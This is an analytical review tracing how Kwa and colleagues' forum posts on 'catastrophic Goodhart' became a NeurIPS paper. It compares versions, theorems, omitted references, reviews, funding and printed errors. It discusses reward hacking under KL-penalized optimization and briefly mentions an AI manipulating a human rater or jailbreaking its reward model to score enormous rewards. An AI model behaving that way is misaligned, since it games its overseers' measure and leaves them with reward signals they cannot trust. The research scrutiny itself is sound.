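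The paper also omits the 2023 discussion of people rating research plans written by an untrusted AI, which had motivated the project. In the required NeurIPS checklist, Kwa and colleagues write that they "discuss some potential applications to long-term safety", but the paper contains only a general statement that the work is meant to make future systems safer.

The paper also omits the comparison with a treacherous turn and the disputed remark that a catastrophic Goodhart policy might be hard to distinguish from the base policy.

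Losing the examples of heavy tails weakens the argument more. Besides financial returns, wealth and sensor errors, the May post listed hydrology and reinforcement-learning agents that exploit physics simulators to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. It also suggested that a system might manipulate a human rater, or jailbreak a model that rates it, into writing down an enormous number. Kwa cited sources for three of these cases. The paper's own measurements found light tails, so its warning is about future rewards, and the abstract bases that warning on how common heavy tails are in real-world applications. Yet the July version gives no example, and the November version gives only financial returns, without a source.

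The paper also omits some of the mathematics in the forum posts, including the proof of the no-harm guarantee and the example of an error that is heavy-tailed but not subexponential. It describes such examples only as "nontrivial to exhibit". Its limitations section doesn't mention environments with random outcomes, which Kwa had still listed in May.

### Between July and November

The largest change in the theory between the two arXiv versions was where the results appear. The July version had the threshold theorems in an appendix. In November, Kwa and colleagues moved the statements of these theorems into the main text as an alternative model of optimization and kept the proofs in the appendix. They also put the results about distributions with a heavy tail (Theorem 1) and a light tail (Theorem 2) together, before the result about policies.

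The new order fixed the theorem numbering. In the July version, theorems and lemmas shared one sequence, so the success theorem for threshold selection was Theorem 8, but the discussion and a footnote still referred to it as Theorem 6. It is Theorem 6 in the November version.

Theorem 4 gained the condition that V has no upper bound. Without it the theorem is false, since the average of a V that never exceeds 1 cannot go to infinity. The 2023 theorem for threshold selection already included this condition. Theorem 4 also needs an assumption of independence, which is less obvious and is still missing.

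The footnote about rewards with a finite range also changed. The July version counted a reward as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution described it well over the values it can take. A reward confined to the range from −1 to 1 could therefore qualify, even though a policy can gain almost nothing from such a reward at a small KL divergence. The November version, which uses the term "effectively heavy-tailed", fits the theorem better because it also requires the reward to reach "sufficiently large values".

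The section on reparameterizing reward first appeared in November. In May, Kwa recommended a bounded reward without mentioning any drawbacks. The new section gives the stock-trading agent as a case where clipping does harm.

The new material added three references: Strathern's article for the wording of Goodhart's law, a paper on Atari research for the practice of clipping scores, and the software used for the PPO run. None of them is about dependent error or penalties other than KL.

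The term "catastrophic Goodhart" became less precise. In 2023 it meant that selection leaves average V unchanged. The paper's abstract uses it for policies with very high reward but no more utility than the base model. The introduction uses it for policies with unlimited proxy reward and vanishing divergence, and leaves V unspecified. A paragraph added to the background section in November uses it for V going to 0 in the limit of optimization. These definitions agree if V is light-tailed in both directions, but not otherwise. For example, a policy whose proxy reward and true utility both rise without limit would count as catastrophic under the introduction's definition.

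### From forum to reference list

The published paper's reference list contains 20 works. It does not include the four forum posts, Garrabrant's taxonomy, or Neyman's essay on noisy trials. The 2023 posts had credited both Garrabrant and Neyman, and had classified the whole project as regressional Goodhart, a category from Garrabrant's taxonomy. The paper uses "regressional" only in the name of a formula by Gao and colleagues.

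Two other works from the 2023 list are missing. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay by the forum author Thrasymachus, explains why the people or things with the most extreme measurements rarely have the most extreme true values. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, proves that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

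Some sources from the forum also appear in the paper. The textbook on heavy-tailed distributions still supports the same lemmas, and Gao and colleagues' paper became much more important. A reader brought up Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources in a comment on the 2023 post, and the model appears in the May post and both arXiv versions.

Kwa and his co-authors do cite informal sources, including a company's blog post about the search method, a post on an academic's blog about subexponential distributions and OpenAI's 2016 post about the boat-racing game. Anonymous review could explain leaving their own posts out of a submission, but not out of the final version, which carries their names.

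Kwa later told forum readers in a comment that the series had become a NeurIPS paper, but the paper doesn't point its readers to the 2023 posts, or to the no-harm proof, exercises and objections found there. Theorems 5 and 6 therefore appear to date from 2024, although they were online in May 2023.

The paper cites Laidlaw and colleagues' work under its earlier title, *Preventing reward hacking with occupancy measure regularization*, as a proposal to penalize changes in the states a policy reaches. It doesn't discuss their guarantee based on chi-squared divergence, which Kwa later welcomed on the forum.

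### The reviews

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Kwa and colleagues as a poster, the usual form of acceptance. Its OpenReview page, which hosts the reviews, could not be opened, so the scores, the assumptions that reviewers questioned and the authors' replies are unknown here.

In an appendix to the paper, Kwa and colleagues write that they added the best-of-N simulation and the PPO run in response to reviewer feedback, to demonstrate the failure with an artificially heavy-tailed reward. This is the only change the paper attributes to reviewers. It suggests that at least one reviewer found the theorems and the light-tailed measurements insufficient, but the appendix does not describe the objection. The condition on V, the reworded footnote and the section on clipping also appeared between July and November, and the paper gives no reason for them.

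Comparing the two arXiv versions wouldn't settle the matter, because the reviewers probably read a different draft. The published checklist seems to describe that draft. It places the limitations in Section 7 and the proof of Theorem 5 in separate supplementary material. But Section 7 is the conclusion in the July version and doesn't exist in the November version, and both versions include the proof in the appendix.

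### What forum readers had already raised

Forum readers had raised most of the obvious objections before the paper existed. Their two main objections were that the 2023 model treated optimization as threshold selection and assumed that error was independent of true utility. The KL theorems resolve the first objection, but resolve the second only for the failure result. The elliptical distributions that one reader proposed as a counterpoint do not appear in the paper.

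Another reader had objected that writing the proxy as true utility V plus error X might be arbitrary. In 2023, Kwa and his coauthor called this decomposition fairly natural but declined to defend it. The paper defends it briefly. Applying both reward functions to a language model's texts yields two random variables, and Kwa and colleagues describe optimizing the proxy as a mix of desirable optimization for V and undesirable optimization for X. They add that too much variance in X can redirect the optimization from V to X. In their own theorems, however, what matters is the tail of X, and a larger variance alone never stops V from growing if the error is normal and independent.

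The LessWrong reviewer who found independence implausible also suggested a more realistic optimizer, which would learn an approximation F of the proxy U and then maximize F. The gap between F and U could then cause a further Goodhart effect. The paper does not analyze this case. Theorem 4 concerns the exact optimum for U, and Theorem 3 concerns a policy constructed with full knowledge of which texts score highly.

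The complaint about the word "catastrophic" changed nothing, since the authors kept the name and put it in the title.

It is impossible to tell whether the reviewers repeated any of this. But the authors had already publicly acknowledged several of the paper's remaining gaps, such as the heavy-tailed V and the random environments.

### Funding and authorship

The 2023 work came out of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Its website lists the paper, with Kwa and Thomas as MATS fellows and Garriga-Alonso as a co-author.

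In his later forum comment, Kwa thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI, for a retroactive grant, meaning one paid after the work is done. He wrote that this grant had made the initial work possible. Further grants from the fund paid for turning the posts into a paper, including the new theory and experiments. The July version of the paper has no acknowledgements, and the November version acknowledges the fund's support in one sentence without separating the grants.

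Garriga-Alonso joined for the paper, and Kwa credits him with helping to write it and handling the exchange with the reviewers. The paper lists Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, and Kwa as independent and at FAR Labs. It lists Thomas at Anthropic, with a note that he did the work while he was not employed there. FAR AI's page for the work is dated 18 July 2024.

### Errors that passed review

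Some of the errors in the proceedings affect the mathematics. Theorem 4 lacks a necessary condition and has a circular proof, the counterexample in the footnote has the wrong limit, and the calculation for the best text found by the search has two wrong signs. The first two matter to anyone building on the positive result.

Other errors are editorial:

- The description of the best-of-N simulation breaks off after the words "showing that overoptimization", so the sentence that should interpret the results is incomplete.
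- The methods section names Llama as one of the two models that scored the random token sequences. The plots and the rest of the text show that it was Starling, and the same mistake is in the July version.
- The main text sends readers to the wrong table for the settings of the search. The July version did this too, with a different wrong number.
- The NeurIPS template's instructions for the checklist are still in the printed paper, including the instruction to delete them.

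The checklist is also out of date in ways that affect how far others can check the work. It lists variation between runs of the search as the only source of error bars, but the Hill plot of Starling's rewards also has them. On reproducing the experiments, it mentions the search settings and the sampling of rewards, but not the PPO run that the authors added during review. The appendix gives that run's software, KL target and limit on answer length, but not the formula that turns the number of "the"s into an error, so readers can't reconstruct how heavy the tail was from the paper alone. The checklist promises code in the supplementary material.
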